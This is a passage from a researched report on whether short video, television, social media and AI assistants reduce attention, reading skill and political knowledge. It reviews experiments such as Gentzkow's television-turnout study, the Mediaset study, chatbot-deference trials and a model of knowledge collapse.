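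*Algorithm-driven Personalization and Digital Addiction* (2022) reports a field experiment on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, that paid some participants to give up the app for four weeks and others to turn off its personal recommendations. Neither change affected cognitive ability. The people who gave up Douyin had worse mental health afterwards, while those who turned off the recommendations later used the app less and felt that they worked more efficiently. Nguyen and colleagues also describe a 2024 study by Lin and others that found poorer attention among heavier viewers in a survey but no significant change in a long-term experiment.

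These null results might mean that clips do little harm and that Castelo's participants benefited from fewer interruptions of all kinds. Or people who gave up one video app may have opened another, or the effect may have been too small for the studies to detect. Watching clips probably reduces attention temporarily, and staying offline for weeks may improve it slightly, but it remains unproven that short video in particular causes a lasting loss.

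Most trials published in 2026 test phone use rather than short video. *Progressive Smartphone Restriction Combined with Psychoeducational Guidance and Pre-Sleep Autonomic Regulation* reports that after 14 days, students slept better and did better on afternoon cognitive tests. The students also received advice and relaxation exercises, so the trial can't show how much of the benefit came from the phone limits.

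In the largest experiment, Alp Sungu, Pradeep Kumar Choudhury and Andreas Bjerre-Nielsen had some classes hand in their phones during lessons. Their working paper put the number of students at nearly 17,000. Marks rose, especially among the weakest students, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Phone-free lessons boost marks, major experiment shows* (2026). The average effect was 0.07 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd. Downes (2026), in *Phones impede learning*, quoted the education writer Mike Caulfield, who was embarrassed that the journal Science had treated so small an effect as sizeable.

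American schools have seen even less. Burland, Carminucci and colleagues (2026), in *Phone-Free Schools and Achievement Growth*, followed 3.3 million students and found that locking phones in pouches raised progress in reading and maths by about 0.01 standard deviations a year. Schools chose when to introduce the pouches, so the estimate is less secure than one from a randomised trial. It was the third large American study in a row to find tiny gains or none, as Barshay (2026) reported in *Three studies in a row show teeny-tiny or zero academic gains*. Burland and colleagues reply that the original decline was also slow. Before the pandemic, the reading scores of 13- and 14-year-olds were falling by 0.016 standard deviations a year, so gains of 0.01 a year could eventually add up if they continued.

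A school ban doesn't stop students from scrolling in the evening. If the damage came mainly from hours of clips at home, these studies would not detect most of it.

### Does literacy itself change reasoning?

The theory that Marriott took from Walter Ong goes deeper than attention. It holds that people who read and write come to think differently, and Ong's evidence included interviews by the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria. In 1931 and 1932 Luria travelled to remote parts of Uzbekistan and Kirghizia, where the government was setting up collective farms and teaching adults to read. In one of the problems he gave villagers, he told them that all bears are white in the far north, where there is snow, and that Novaya Zemlya is in the far north. He then asked what colour the bears there are.

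Many villagers who could not read declined to answer. One man replied that he had only ever seen a black bear. When pressed, he said he could believe an old man who had been there and seen a white one, but he had not seen one himself and so could not say. Villagers with even a little schooling usually gave the expected answer. Luria also showed people a hammer, a saw, a hatchet and a log, and asked which did not belong. The schooled villagers picked the log because the others were tools, but those who could not read often insisted that all four belonged together because a saw is useless without wood.

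Luria concluded that literacy and collective work had taught people to reason abstractly. But the villagers who could read had also attended classes and helped run the new farms, so he could not tell which experience had made the difference. The man with the black bear was also probably able to reason. He set a condition for believing a claim, observed that nobody had met it, and withheld judgement. He had refused to accept a stranger's premise, which is different from failing to see what follows from it. Maria Dias, Antonio Roazzi and Paul Harris found in 2005 that unschooled adults in Brazil did much better on such problems when the researchers set them on a distant planet, where nobody could be expected to rely on experience.

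Sylvia Scribner and Michael Cole found a way to separate the effects of literacy from those of school by studying the Vai people of Liberia, who invented their own script in the nineteenth century and teach it to one another informally. In the 1970s, some Vai could read only this script, others had learned Arabic to study the Qur'an, others had learned English at school, and many could not read at all. If reading itself transformed the mind, people who had learned the Vai script at home should have done better than those who could not read.

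In *The Psychology of Literacy* (1981), Scribner and Cole reported that people who read Vai but had never been to school did about as well as non-readers on most tests of logic and abstract thinking. Schooling did help, especially with explaining answers. Reading Vai brought narrower benefits that matched how people used the script. For example, Vai readers wrote a lot of letters, and they were better than non-readers at explaining a board game to someone who had never seen it.

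This is strong evidence against the idea that knowing how to read is enough to make people logical. It is weaker evidence against Marriott, because the Vai used their script mainly for letters and records and had no large literature of long arguments. Nobody has found a society that reads long arguments but has no schools, so the effect of such reading alone is unknown. Scribner and Cole's results do suggest that people get better at the particular things they practise. A country might lose very little of its capacity for sustained reasoning if adults gave up novels but schools still made every pupil build and defend an argument. It might lose more if schools replaced whole books with short extracts, even if everyone could still read.

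### Lost ability or lost willingness

Time diaries and viewing figures cannot show whether people have lost the ability to follow a long argument, even when they try hard, or only the willingness, and so watch something else instead. Much of the writing about the decline of reading does not distinguish between the two.

The evidence of lost willingness is stronger for adults. Renjie Bao, an economist at Princeton, studied an American platform that sells dramas in one-minute episodes, and used the bundles of credit people bought to estimate how much they had planned to watch. Paying viewers watched 82.1 per cent more than that, according to an abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Short Videos, Big Self-Control Problems* (2026), so somebody who meant to watch 20 episodes would typically watch about 36. Bao estimates that the temptation to continue lasts 11 minutes on average, so it is still present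 when each one-minute episode ends, whereas it has time to fade during a full-length film.

People know they have this problem. Brookings' *Digital addiction evidence and policy implications* describes an experiment in which 89 per cent of those who could set their own daily limits on social media did so without being paid, and their use fell and stayed down. Telling people to cut back works much less well. *Does limiting Instagram and TikTok actually improve mental health?* (Dolan, 2026) reports on four experiments with more than 870 young adults, the vast majority of whom went over the 30 or 60 minutes a day that researchers had asked them to keep to.

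The underlying ability to concentrate may be largely intact. *Regular Exercise Correlates With Enhanced Self‐Control and Prefrontal Function* found that heavy viewers of short video were slower than light viewers on a test of self-control but made no more mistakes. If two weeks offline really did improve attention in Castelo's trial, years of phone use had probably not destroyed it. Recovering the stamina to read a 200-page report could take longer than improving at a five-minute picture test, but no trial has measured that.

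Among teenagers, however, the fall in reading scores looks like a real loss of skill, though unwillingness to read may well have come first. An adult who stops reading at 40 has already had decades of practice, but a child who never chooses a long book may not develop the skill at all.

If people can still reason at length but seldom choose to, it could help to set aside time for it or to change the apps, for example with the default limits and built-in breaks that did well in Bao's simulations. A regulator whose job is to read a technical report on an AI system will probably read it if given a quiet office and a deadline, however many clips they watch at home. Voters have no such obligation, so among them lost willingness may do nearly as much harm as lost ability. If people lack the ability, time and quiet will not be enough. They will need years of teaching, which would come too late for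 anyone who has to make decisions about AI in the next few years.

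## What people learn about politics from different media

Voters who can concentrate well will still know little about politics if hardly any political material reaches them. A medium can affect how much political material people see, how well they learn from it, and how they vote. These effects do not have to occur together. People could learn well from a feed that contains almost nothing worth learning about politics, and a television channel with no news could still change an election.

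### How much politics a feed delivers

To study what TikTok shows people, researchers create fake accounts that imitate users with known interests and record every video that appears. In *Exposure to news and political content on TikTok*, Ge, Gautam and colleagues (2026) ran about 200 such accounts around the 2024 US election and collected more than 217,000 different videos. Accounts that engaged only with news and politics received, on average, fewer than 0.30 news videos and 1.60 political videos per session. Far more of the election material came from ordinary users than from news organisations.

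*How candidates evoke identity and issues on TikTok* (2025) describes a very similar set of accounts, which used the app for half an hour every morning and evening. If Ge's accounts did the same, somebody looking for news would have to watch for more than an hour and a half to see one news video. These audits record only what the algorithm recommends, but a real person could also search for news or go straight to a broadcaster's page.

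Other feeds can be much more political. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) reports that political content made up about 9.7 per cent of the feed of a TikTok account that followed German politics and 41 per cent of the feed of an Instagram account that followed American politics. The gap may have little to do with the platforms, since there was only one account on each and the elections were different. But both figures suggest that a determined user can train a feed to show political content.

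*TikToking To Voters?* (2026) examined 680 TikTok videos that the Trump and Harris campaigns posted in 2024 and found that explicit policy content was relatively uncommon. *Toxic politics and TikTok engagement in the 2024 U.S. election* (Biswas, Sabet and Lin, 2025) examined 51,680 political videos and found that toxic and partisan ones consistently drew more engagement. A recommendation system that favours engagement will tend to spread those videos further.

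### Learning from what arrives

Giving people more news, even in print, does not guarantee that they learn from it. Gerber, Karlan and Bergan gave randomly chosen people a free subscription to the Washington Post or the Washington Times before Virginia's 2005 election for governor. The papers had no detectable effect on what people knew about politics or on whether they voted that year, perhaps because some recipients didn't read them.

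To test whether format matters, researchers have to keep the information the same. A 2025 field experiment did this, with 902 people in its first wave and 663 in its second. Under the plan registered in *Informal Learning Processes on Social Media* (Frauhammer and Dreston, 2024), some participants would follow an Instagram channel that posted facts about the deep sea on four consecutive days. Others would get the same information on the same days in an email newsletter. A third group would see the Instagram posts along with two questions a day, such as which fact had surprised them most. Everyone would answer twelve multiple-choice questions before and after.

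In an experiment in the dissertation *How Do We Know What We Know?*, people learned less about the deep sea from Instagram posts than from a newsletter, but Instagram users who also got two questions a day learned as much as the newsletter's readers. The questions may have made people think harder about the facts, or may only have stopped them from tapping past the posts. Either way, the result would be surprising if social media had damaged people's ability to learn. The experiment is weaker evidence about political learning, because few people have loyalties about the deep sea and participants only had to remember facts, not follow an argument. About a quarter of them also dropped out between waves.

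Participants who learned less on Instagram also felt that they knew less. That result goes against the common worry that social media makes people feel informed without informing them. *Navigating Social Media News Use* (Dreston and Neubaum, 2025) describes this effect as a consistent research finding. Voters who know they are ignorant of a subject can look it up or rely on someone they trust, but overconfident voters have no reason to do either.

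Short videos can also teach facts about politics. In *From laughing to learning* (2026), 794 Americans aged 18 to 35 spent five minutes watching five TikTok videos. One group saw satirical sketches about the war in Ukraine, another saw explainers on the same topics, and a control group saw videos unrelated to war or politics. The first two groups then did better than the control group on five statements about the war. The type of video accounted for 2 per cent of the variation in scores. If the sketches and explainers taught equally well, that corresponds to a gain of about 0.3 standard deviations, which would lift an average person in the control group from the 50th percentile to about the 62nd.

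The test covered the content of the videos and came right after them, so the experiment doesn't show how much people remembered a week later. It can't show whether text would have taught more either, because no one read an article about the war. Cynicism about the war also rose, but the evidence for this is weaker. The difference in cynicism across all three groups was barely statistically significant. The satire group scored about 0.13 points higher than the control group on a five-point scale, but that difference alone narrowly missed significance. Explainers did not clearly make people more cynical.

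*Following news on social media boosts knowledge, belief accuracy and trust* (Altay, Hoes and Wojcieszak, 2025) reports a longer trial, in which 3,395 people in France and Germany were asked to follow two accounts on Instagram or WhatsApp for two weeks, with notifications on. Some were assigned accounts run by news organisations, and the others were assigned accounts about cooking, cinema or art. Following the news accounts raised people's knowledge of current affairs.

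These results seem to conflict with Eran Amsalem and Alon Zoizner's meta-analysis of 76 studies, which found no sign in observational studies that people learn about politics from social media, and only small gains in experiments. Judging by the TikTok audit, the likely explanation is that experimenters make sure news reaches participants, while very little may reach people in everyday use.

### Paying people to leave

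People who quit Facebook for an experiment in 2018 became less informed about the news and less polarised on political issues. Before that year's midterm elections, Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid a random group of American users about $100 each to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. The users' knowledge of the news fell by 0.19 standard deviations, enough to take an average user from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd. Quitting freed about an hour a day, and they spent part of it watching television and seeing friends.

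In a much larger trial before the 2020 election, led by several of the same researchers, some users left Facebook or Instagram for six weeks. Quitting Facebook had no significant effect on an overall index of knowledge. Further analysis suggested that those who quit knew less about general news but may also have believed fewer false stories. Leaving either platform reduced political participation, mostly online, but had almost no effect on turnout.

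Users therefore seem to have learned slightly more about the news from Facebook than from whatever they did without it. This does not mean Facebook kept them well informed, and the finding may not apply to TikTok. Facebook carried many links to articles in 2018, and people who quit a feed with almost no news would not miss much news by leaving.

### Television and American turnout

For effects slower than these trials could detect, the best evidence comes from television, because accidents in its early history created natural experiments.

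The US government licensed commercial television in 1941, then banned new stations during the Second World War to save materials. It stopped issuing licences again from 1948 to 1952 because neighbouring stations were interfering with each other. As a result, some places got television more than ten years before others. Gentzkow (2006), in *Television and Voter Turnout*, used these delays to estimate how television affected voting.

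Gentzkow compared how turnout changed in counties after they got television with how it changed over the same years in counties in the same region that didn't have it yet. This removes the effect of permanent differences between counties and of changes that affected a whole region at once. But the largest and richest cities got television first, and their turnout might have fallen anyway.

To deal with this, Gentzkow used the fact that a station's signal reached about 100 miles. Newton County, Indiana, had no urban population and only 27 people per square mile, but it got television early because it was within range of Chicago. Gentzkow could therefore compare equally rural counties that got television early and late. He divided the counties into thirds by each of six characteristics, including population, density and income, and estimated the effect separately in all 18 groups. Television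 lowered turnout in every group, and in 17 of them the drop was too large to attribute to chance.

In midterm elections, when there is no presidential race, television reduced turnout by about 0.2 percentage points a year, or 2 points a decade. In presidential elections the estimate was 0.07 points a year, and the true effect could easily be zero. In Gentzkow's preferred model, television had lowered midterm turnout outside the South by 5.6 points by 1970, about half of the 11-point decline between the 1950s and the last two decades of the century. Estimates from other versions of the model ranged from 4.1 to 9.5 points, and Gentzkow advises a great deal of caution about the size of the effect.

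The likely reason is that television took people away from media with more political news. Until 1963, the evening news on NBC and CBS lasted fifteen minutes, and the full text of a national bulletin from the 1950s would have filled three columns of a newspaper's front page. In a 1952 survey, people in counties with television were 11 percentage points less likely to have read about the campaign in a newspaper and 28 points less likely to have heard speeches or discussions about it on the radio.

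People in television counties also knew less about the candidates. Among those who intended to vote, they were 25 percentage points less likely to name a real House candidate they planned to support. That estimate looks implausibly large, since only 26 per cent of the whole sample could name one, and the margin of error means the gap could be anywhere from about 2 to 47 points. The survey also covered a single year, so Gentzkow could not compare the same places before and after television arrived. It is easier to believe that television reduced knowledge of the candidates than that it did so by this much.

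Two other natural experiments fit the same explanation. A strike stopped Pittsburgh's newspapers for eight months in 1992, but people there still had television. A study by Jeffery Mondak, which Gentzkow cites, found that they knew less about the House race than similar people in a nearby county, but just as much about the presidential race. Radio seems to have had the opposite effect to television. David Strömberg found that its spread in the 1930s raised turnout in elections for governor. Gentzkow suggests that radio did less harm to newspapers because people could listen and read at the same time, and that it carried more politics than television later did.

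### Entertainment television in Italy

After 1976, Italian law allowed private television, but only at the local level. Silvio Berlusconi got round this limit by having local stations broadcast the same programmes at the same time, and in the early 1980s he built a national network, later called Mediaset. About half of the population could receive it with a good signal by 1985, and almost everyone could by 1990. It showed almost only entertainment and films until it introduced news in 1991. The state broadcaster, RAI, devoted about a third of its airtime to news and more than a fifth to educational programmes.

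Durante, Pinotti and Tesei (2019), in *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV*, compared places that could watch Mediaset early with places that got it later. They used engineering software and the position and power of all 1,710 Mediaset transmitters in 1985 to calculate how strong the signal was in each municipality, and how strong it would have been without mountains in the way. Two neighbouring towns might be equally far from a transmitter, but a ridge could block the signal to one of them. By comparing towns in the same small area and adjusting for the signal they would have had without the mountains, they came close to comparing places that differed only by luck. Signal strength did not predict how the towns had voted between 1976 and 1992.

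Berlusconi first ran for office in 1994 with a new party, Forza Italia. Its vote share was about 0.85 percentage points higher where the 1985 television signal was one standard deviation stronger. People in towns with early access had watched for only about three years longer than people elsewhere, so Durante and colleagues scaled up the result to cover the whole 1980s, assuming that each extra year of viewing has the same effect. They estimated that without entertainment television the party would have lost about 1.5 percentage points of its 21 per cent national vote, and its coalition would have won 18 fewer of 463 seats.

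The advantage lasted through the 2008 election but disappeared in 2013, when the same towns gave about half a percentage point more of their vote to the Five Star Movement, a new populist party with different policies. In surveys, people in places with early access were more likely to agree that politicians only want your vote, but no more likely to oppose abortion or same-sex couples' rights. They seem to have become more receptive to populism in general rather than more conservative.

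The effect came almost entirely from people who had been under ten or at least 55 in 1985, the age groups that watched the most television. The older group got used to the channels and went on to watch their news programmes, which favoured Berlusconi. Slanted news could explain the effect in this group without any change in how they thought.

People who had been children at the time showed signs of deeper changes. Where the signal was one standard deviation stronger, they were about 15 percentage points less likely as adults to be interested in politics, and 10 points less likely to belong to an association such as a union or a party. They also scored lower on the OECD's adult skills tests, by about a quarter of a standard deviation in numeracy and a fifth of a standard deviation in literacy. These estimates come from a small sample, and the literacy result could be due to chance. Military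 tests of 1.36 million conscripts, which allow a much more precise estimate, showed an average loss of between 0.02 and 0.05 points on a seven-point scale.

Turnout did not fall in the Italian towns with early access to entertainment television. Entertainment television therefore does not reduce voting everywhere, though it may change which party people choose.

### Format or content

Most of the measured harm seems to come from what a medium carries and what it replaces. Mediaset and RAI used the same format but offered very different programmes. DellaVigna and Kaplan (2007) found in *The Fox News effect* that Republicans gained 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points between 1996 and 2000 in US towns where Fox News became available, although those towns already had television news. Radio raised turnout while television lowered it, though neither is print. The effect on children also depends on the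 programmes and on what the children would otherwise have done. Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro found that television slightly improved American children's test scores in the 1950s.

The newsletter experiment showed that format makes some difference, but a couple of questions a day removed the difference. That result favours adding prompts to feeds over persuading everyone to go back to newspapers.

However, a feed's format influences its content. A newspaper editor can put a dull but important story on the front page, and readers will at least see the headline. A system that chooses every clip by predicting whether the viewer will keep watching does not select for importance. Better videos about policy would therefore teach few people unless platforms also recommended them.

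None of these studies tested long-form deliberation. Participants had to recognise facts, name candidates or say whether they agreed with short statements. Someone could pass all of these tests and still be unable to judge whether a safety law contains a loophole. The attention research suggests that rapid clips might harm that kind of judgement more than they harm performance on these tests, at least for a short time after viewing, but nobody has tested this by giving people the same policy argument as a series of clips and as an essay.

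### From television to feeds

Gentzkow's explanation applies to the internet better than the size of the effect does. Alessandro Gavazza, Mattia Nardotto and Tommaso Valletti (2019) studied the spread of broadband in Britain and found that it displaced radio and newspapers and lowered turnout in local elections, mostly among younger and less educated people. Their study is closer to the present than any study of television, but it covers the internet as a whole. No natural experiment of similar quality exists for short-form video, partly because TikTok became available almost everywhere at once.

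The null results on social media do not rule out slow damage like the damage television caused. If television lowered midterm turnout by 0.2 percentage points a year, it would have lowered it by about 0.02 points in six weeks, far too little for the 2020 deactivation trial to detect. In *What Is the Effect of Political Influencers on TikTok?* (2025), Alsharawy, Anstett and Landgrave reported that political TikTok videos made young adults at an American university feel more negative emotion but seemed to leave their political attitudes unchanged. In Italy, television's largest effects on people's thinking appeared decades later, among those who had started watching as children.

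Feeds could also do less harm than television did. Television in the 1950s replaced newspapers and radio that were full of local politics. TikTok mostly competes with television and other apps, so its users may have less political information to lose. People interested in politics can also follow news accounts, an option Mediaset's viewers did not have on its channels in the 1980s. Feeds might instead widen the gap between people who seek out news and people who never see any, which would not show up in average turnout or knowledge.

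Television most reduced people's knowledge of the races it covered least. If feeds have a similar effect, voters will still hear about a dramatic AI accident or a famous executive's warning, but they will probably hear much less about the details of a proposed testing law. A well-made two-minute explainer could teach them some of those details if the algorithm showed it to them.

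## What AI-generated content and AI assistance add

Generative AI makes it almost free to produce a two-minute explainer about a proposed testing law, whether accurate or misleading. The declines in reading and test scores began years before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so generative AI cannot have started them, but it could deepen them or make up for part of the loss.

*AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026), a paper by thirty researchers, describes three ways AI could damage people's collective ability to reason. AI can persuade and manipulate people, sometimes without anyone intending it, as when a chatbot flatters its users. People can let AI think for them. And people and AI systems can learn from each other's output in a loop that narrows the range of ideas available to both. Yang and colleagues expect these processes to amplify one another and warn that societies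 may have to act before they lose the capacity to deal with risks of any kind, including those from AI.

This is an argument about risk, not a prediction. The same researchers think AI could improve public reasoning more than ever before, though not by default. Three of them, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, ran the best-known trial in which a chatbot talked people out of false beliefs.

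### More content for the same attention

*AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a March 2026 working draft by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, argues that plausible content is now far easier to produce than to check. It opens with phone calls from January 2024 in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice urged New Hampshire voters to save their vote for November. The calls reached an estimated 25,000 voters days before the state's presidential primary. Mark Andrejevic's *Protect Information Systems to Preserve Attention*, in Issues in Science and Technology, makes the broader point that attention becomes the scarce resource once automatically generated content floods the information environment.

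Feeds already held more than anyone could watch before AI-generated clips arrived. Somebody who spends an hour a day on TikTok will see an hour of clips however many AI adds, so AI clips matter only if they hold viewers for longer or displace something better. The 2024 audit of TikTok found so little news, even on accounts used to look for it, that AI clips would have had little news to displace. They could do more damage on platforms where people still see a fair amount of politics.

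The volume of AI-generated text is a bigger problem for people who have a duty to read what they receive. American agencies must consider the public's comments before they make a rule. A long, well-argued comment used to be a sign that somebody knew or cared about the subject, but AI removes that signal. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues point out that checking people's identities would not restore it, because every comment might come from a real person who spent ten seconds on it.

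Agencies received fake public comments in bulk before generative AI. When the Federal Communications Commission asked for comments on internet regulation in 2017, it received more than 22 million, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. One college student had submitted 7.7 million of them under invented names. AI makes such campaigns harder to spot because it can word every comment differently. This would badly mislead a regulator that counts comments, but it would do less harm to one that looks for objections it has not yet considered. A good objection to a testing rule is useful whether a person or an AI wrote it, although someone would still have to find it among the other comments.

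### Summaries in place of the text

AI summaries offer a way to cope with all this text, and many people see them without asking for them. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 and found that they clicked on a search result in 8 per cent of visits when Google showed an AI summary and in 15 per cent when it did not. Google chooses which questions get a summary, so the two groups of searches may have differed in other ways.

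People seem to learn less deeply from a summary than from finding the same material themselves. In seven experiments with more than 10,000 participants, Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun (2025) had some people research a topic with an AI chatbot and others with ordinary web search. In one task, participants then wrote advice for someone starting a garden. The chatbot users spent less time on the task, felt they had learned less, and wrote sparser advice. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026) points out that this evidence is limited because little depended on the advice, participants rated their own learning, and nobody had to weigh conflicting sources.

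AI summaries can leave out the conditions on a finding, which matters for AI policy. Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee (2025) compared scientific papers with thousands of summaries by ten AI models. The odds that a summary stated a finding too broadly were nearly five times as high for the models as for human experts. A model might turn "the drug helped the patients in this trial" into "the drug helps patients". A similar change would turn "the system behaved safely in these tests" into "the system is safe", omitting the condition on which the argument depends. Newer models may make this mistake less often, and users can ask for the conditions, but only if they suspect there are some.

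Full reading is also too harsh a standard for judging summaries for most people. Few adults could follow a long technical document, and hardly any of those who could will open a 200-page safety report. For everyone else, the alternative to a summary is a headline or nothing. The loss from relying on summaries is clearest among legislators' staff and regulators, who might otherwise have read the original.

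### Handing over the judgement

A person who reads a summary still decides what to think. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) studies people who let a chatbot decide for them. It distinguishes cognitive offloading, where people use a tool to help their own reasoning, from "cognitive surrender", where they adopt its answer with little or no scrutiny.

Shaw and Nave used puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. In the first experiment, 359 people each answered seven such questions. About a third worked alone, and the rest could consult a chatbot, GPT-4o. Shaw and Nave had secretly instructed the chatbot to give the right answer to some questions, chosen at random, and to give the tempting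 wrong answer to the others with a confident explanation.

People working alone got 45.8 per cent of the questions right. Those with access to the chatbot got 71.0 per cent right when it was set to be correct and 31.5 per cent when it was set to be wrong. They consulted it on just over half of the questions, and when they consulted it and it was wrong, they followed its answer 80 per cent of the time. They were also about 12 points more confident on a 100-point scale than people working alone, though the chatbot was wrong about half the time.

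On these figures, a person with access to a chatbot that is right with probability *p* answers 31.5 + 39.5*p* per cent of the questions correctly on average. Access therefore helps once *p* exceeds about 0.36, when the average passes the 45.8 per cent scored by people working alone. A chatbot that was right 95 per cent of the time would raise the average to about 69 per cent, even if people checked its answers no more carefully than they did here. Current models rarely fail at puzzles like these. Shaw told Pillay (2026), in *Are We Losing Our Minds to AI?*, that relying on AI is sometimes sensible.

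The experiment is weak evidence that chatbots make people's answers worse, but much better evidence that people fail to notice when a chatbot is wrong. That failure matters most when a mistake would have serious consequences and the answer is hard to check, as with whether a company's safety case is sound. Wharton Executive Education (2026) reports a larger claim, that AI now influences decisions as much as intuition and deliberation do, but seven short puzzles cannot establish that.

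People check more when they have a reason to. In another experiment, with 450 participants, Shaw and Nave paid some of them 20 cents and a lottery ticket for each right answer and told them after every question whether they were right. The share who rejected the chatbot's wrong answers rose from 20 to 42 per cent. Even so, the paid group got only 45.5 per cent right when the chatbot was set to give wrong answers, compared with 64.2 per cent when they had to answer without it. Voters get neither the payment nor the feedback. An official might have a career at stake, but could wait years to learn whether a judgement about an AI system was correct.

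Zhi and colleagues tested something much closer to long-form deliberation. They asked 393 Americans to imagine sitting on a city council. A company that had polluted the water offered to deal with the contamination if the city dropped its lawsuits and gave up any future claims. Participants received seven documents, including a leaked estimate of the costs, a campaign group's pamphlet and a government brochure on the chemical, and had to write an essay defending their decision. Some had 10 minutes and others 30. Some could use GPT-4o throughout, some only in the first third, some only in the last third, and some not at all. Essays earned points for valid arguments, for citing the documents and for judging whether a source was trustworthy, and lost points for invented claims, repetition and writing errors.

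When people had only 10 minutes, their essays averaged 3.80 points if they had AI only early on and 3.49 if they had it throughout, compared with 2.75 without it. With 30 minutes, people who began on their own tended to write better essays than those who started with AI. The extra time greatly improved the work of those who started alone but did little for those who started with AI. People who had AI from the start also remembered less of the documents than those who never had it. According to Pillay, the researchers' explanation is that early users settled on the chatbot's framing and narrowed their thinking too soon.

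People who thought first and consulted AI late made about as many arguments as people without AI, but their essays were less one-sided, presumably because the chatbot raised opposing points. An official with enough time could therefore gain from AI by reading the documents before consulting it. However, each group had only about 40 to 50 people, and the advantage of starting without AI was a trend across groups in the essays, though it was clearer in the memory test. Participants' ratings of their own critical thinking hardly differed between groups, so they probably could not tell which approach worked better.

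Both experiments lasted less than an hour and used a model from 2024, so neither can show whether people lose skill over years of use. The best evidence that they might comes from medicine. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied Polish doctors who had begun to use AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the share of patients in whom the doctors found a growth fell from 28 per cent before AI was introduced to 22 per cent afterwards. The study compared two periods and was not a randomised trial, so other changes at the clinics could explain some of the drop.

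Sam Gilbert, who studies cognition at University College London, doubts that AI will make people broadly less skilled. He told Pillay that technology changes people's incentives to use an ability but does not destroy the ability, as maps removed the need to memorise routes. As with short video, his argument is less reassuring about people who have not yet acquired the skill. Zana Buçinca, who researches how people work with AI, observed in the same article that everyone expects experts to catch AI's mistakes while AI removes the practice that makes people experts.

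A further worry is that people can adopt political opinions from AI, as well as answers. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026) sets three conditions for this. The person adopts the belief at least partly because of what the AI wrote, reasons from it or acts on it, and continues to do so later and in other situations. Shaw and Nave's participants met the first condition and perhaps the second. Testing the third would require following people for months to see, for instance, whether a voter who adopted a chatbot's view on AI licensing still held it at the next election.

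### How a society could stop learning

People who work things out for themselves often leave behind knowledge that others can use. Following good advice instead may therefore leave others worse off, even though the person who follows it loses nothing at the time. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) model this idea mathematically in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*.

Every decision in the model requires two kinds of knowledge. General knowledge is useful to everyone, such as how a disease works. Specific knowledge concerns one case, such as a particular patient's symptoms. The effort of learning produces both. A programmer who tracks down a rare bug repairs their own system and can also post the solution online, where nearly all of the benefit goes to strangers. AI gives people advice about their own case, so they make less effort, and fewer solutions appear online. The main quantities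 are:

- *X*, the stock of general knowledge, measured by its precision (a higher value means smaller errors).
- *e*, the effort one person puts into learning. It costs *e*^α/α, where α is greater than 1.
- τ, the precision of the AI's advice about a person's own case.
- *Y* = *s* + λ*e* + τ, everything a person knows about their own case. Here *s* is what they knew beforehand, and λ is how much they learn per unit of effort.
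- *k*, how much general knowledge a community gains when everyone makes one unit of effort. It is larger when more people share what they learn.
- *d*, how fast general knowledge goes out of date.

Let *G*(*X*) be the chance that a person's general knowledge is accurate enough, and *G*(*Y*) the chance that their specific knowledge is. In the simplest version both must be, so people choose the effort that maximises *G*(*X*) × *G*(*Y*) − *e*^α/α. Better AI advice raises *Y* without any effort, which makes further effort less worthwhile. More general knowledge makes effort more worthwhile. The next generation then inherits

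*X*(next) = 1 / (*d* + 1/(*X* + *ke*)).

General knowledge can collapse to zero and stay there if α − 1 < 1/4. When the stock of general knowledge, *X*, is already small, keeping it from shrinking takes effort proportional to *X*², but people choose effort proportional to *X* raised to the power 1/(2(α − 1)). If α is 1.2, that power is 2.5. When the stock halves, the effort needed then falls to 25 per cent of its old level, but the effort people make falls to 18 per cent, so the stock shrinks again. If α is 1.5, the power is 1, so people's effort falls only to 50 per cent and the stock recovers.

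When α − 1 is below 1/4, a society with enough general knowledge can still keep it if AI advice is not too precise. If the precision of that advice, τ, exceeds a critical value, the stock of general knowledge collapses whatever its starting level. The table illustrates this with invented numbers (α = 1.2, *s* = 1, λ = 4, *k* = 26, *d* = 0.1). AI is introduced with τ = 1, so its advice is as informative as what people already knew about their own case.

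| Generation | General knowledge (*X*) | Effort (*e*) | Chance of a successful decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 4.0 | 0.102 | 73% |
| 1st with AI | 4.0 | 0.009 | 81% |
| 2nd | 3.0 | 0.007 | 77% |
| 4th | 2.0 | 0.005 | 71% |
| 11th | 1.1 | 0.002 | 59% |

The first generation puts in less than a tenth of the effort people made before AI and makes better decisions, because it still has the knowledge earlier generations built up. By the fourth generation, people make worse decisions than they did before AI, and general knowledge keeps shrinking towards zero. A trial that compared people with and without AI in the first generation would show only the benefit.

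The collapse depends on strong assumptions. The condition on α means that a 1 per cent fall in the reward for effort cuts effort by more than 4 per cent. By comparison, most estimates suggest that people increase their work by well under 1 per cent when their wages rise by 1 per cent. Acemoglu and colleagues note that professional standards, such as years of compulsory medical training, would weaken the response by keeping effort above a minimum. When α − 1 is above 1/4, general knowledge declines as AI improves but does not collapse at any given level of precision. Some AI advice then makes people better off, though under a further technical assumption very precise advice still makes them worse off in the long run.

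The basic model also assumes that specific knowledge is worthless without general knowledge, and that AI produces no general knowledge. The second assumption is already doubtful, since AI has helped scientists design new proteins, an example Acemoglu and colleagues give. They show that if AI adds some general knowledge, some remains even after a collapse. They also find that anything that helps people pool what they learn makes everyone better off, and AI could help with this pooling.

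Some early evidence fits the model. Activity has fallen on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, as people turn to AI instead. The pattern seems similar on Wikipedia for subjects where ChatGPT is a good substitute. This evidence shows that programmers and readers contribute less to a shared stock of knowledge, but not that they know less.

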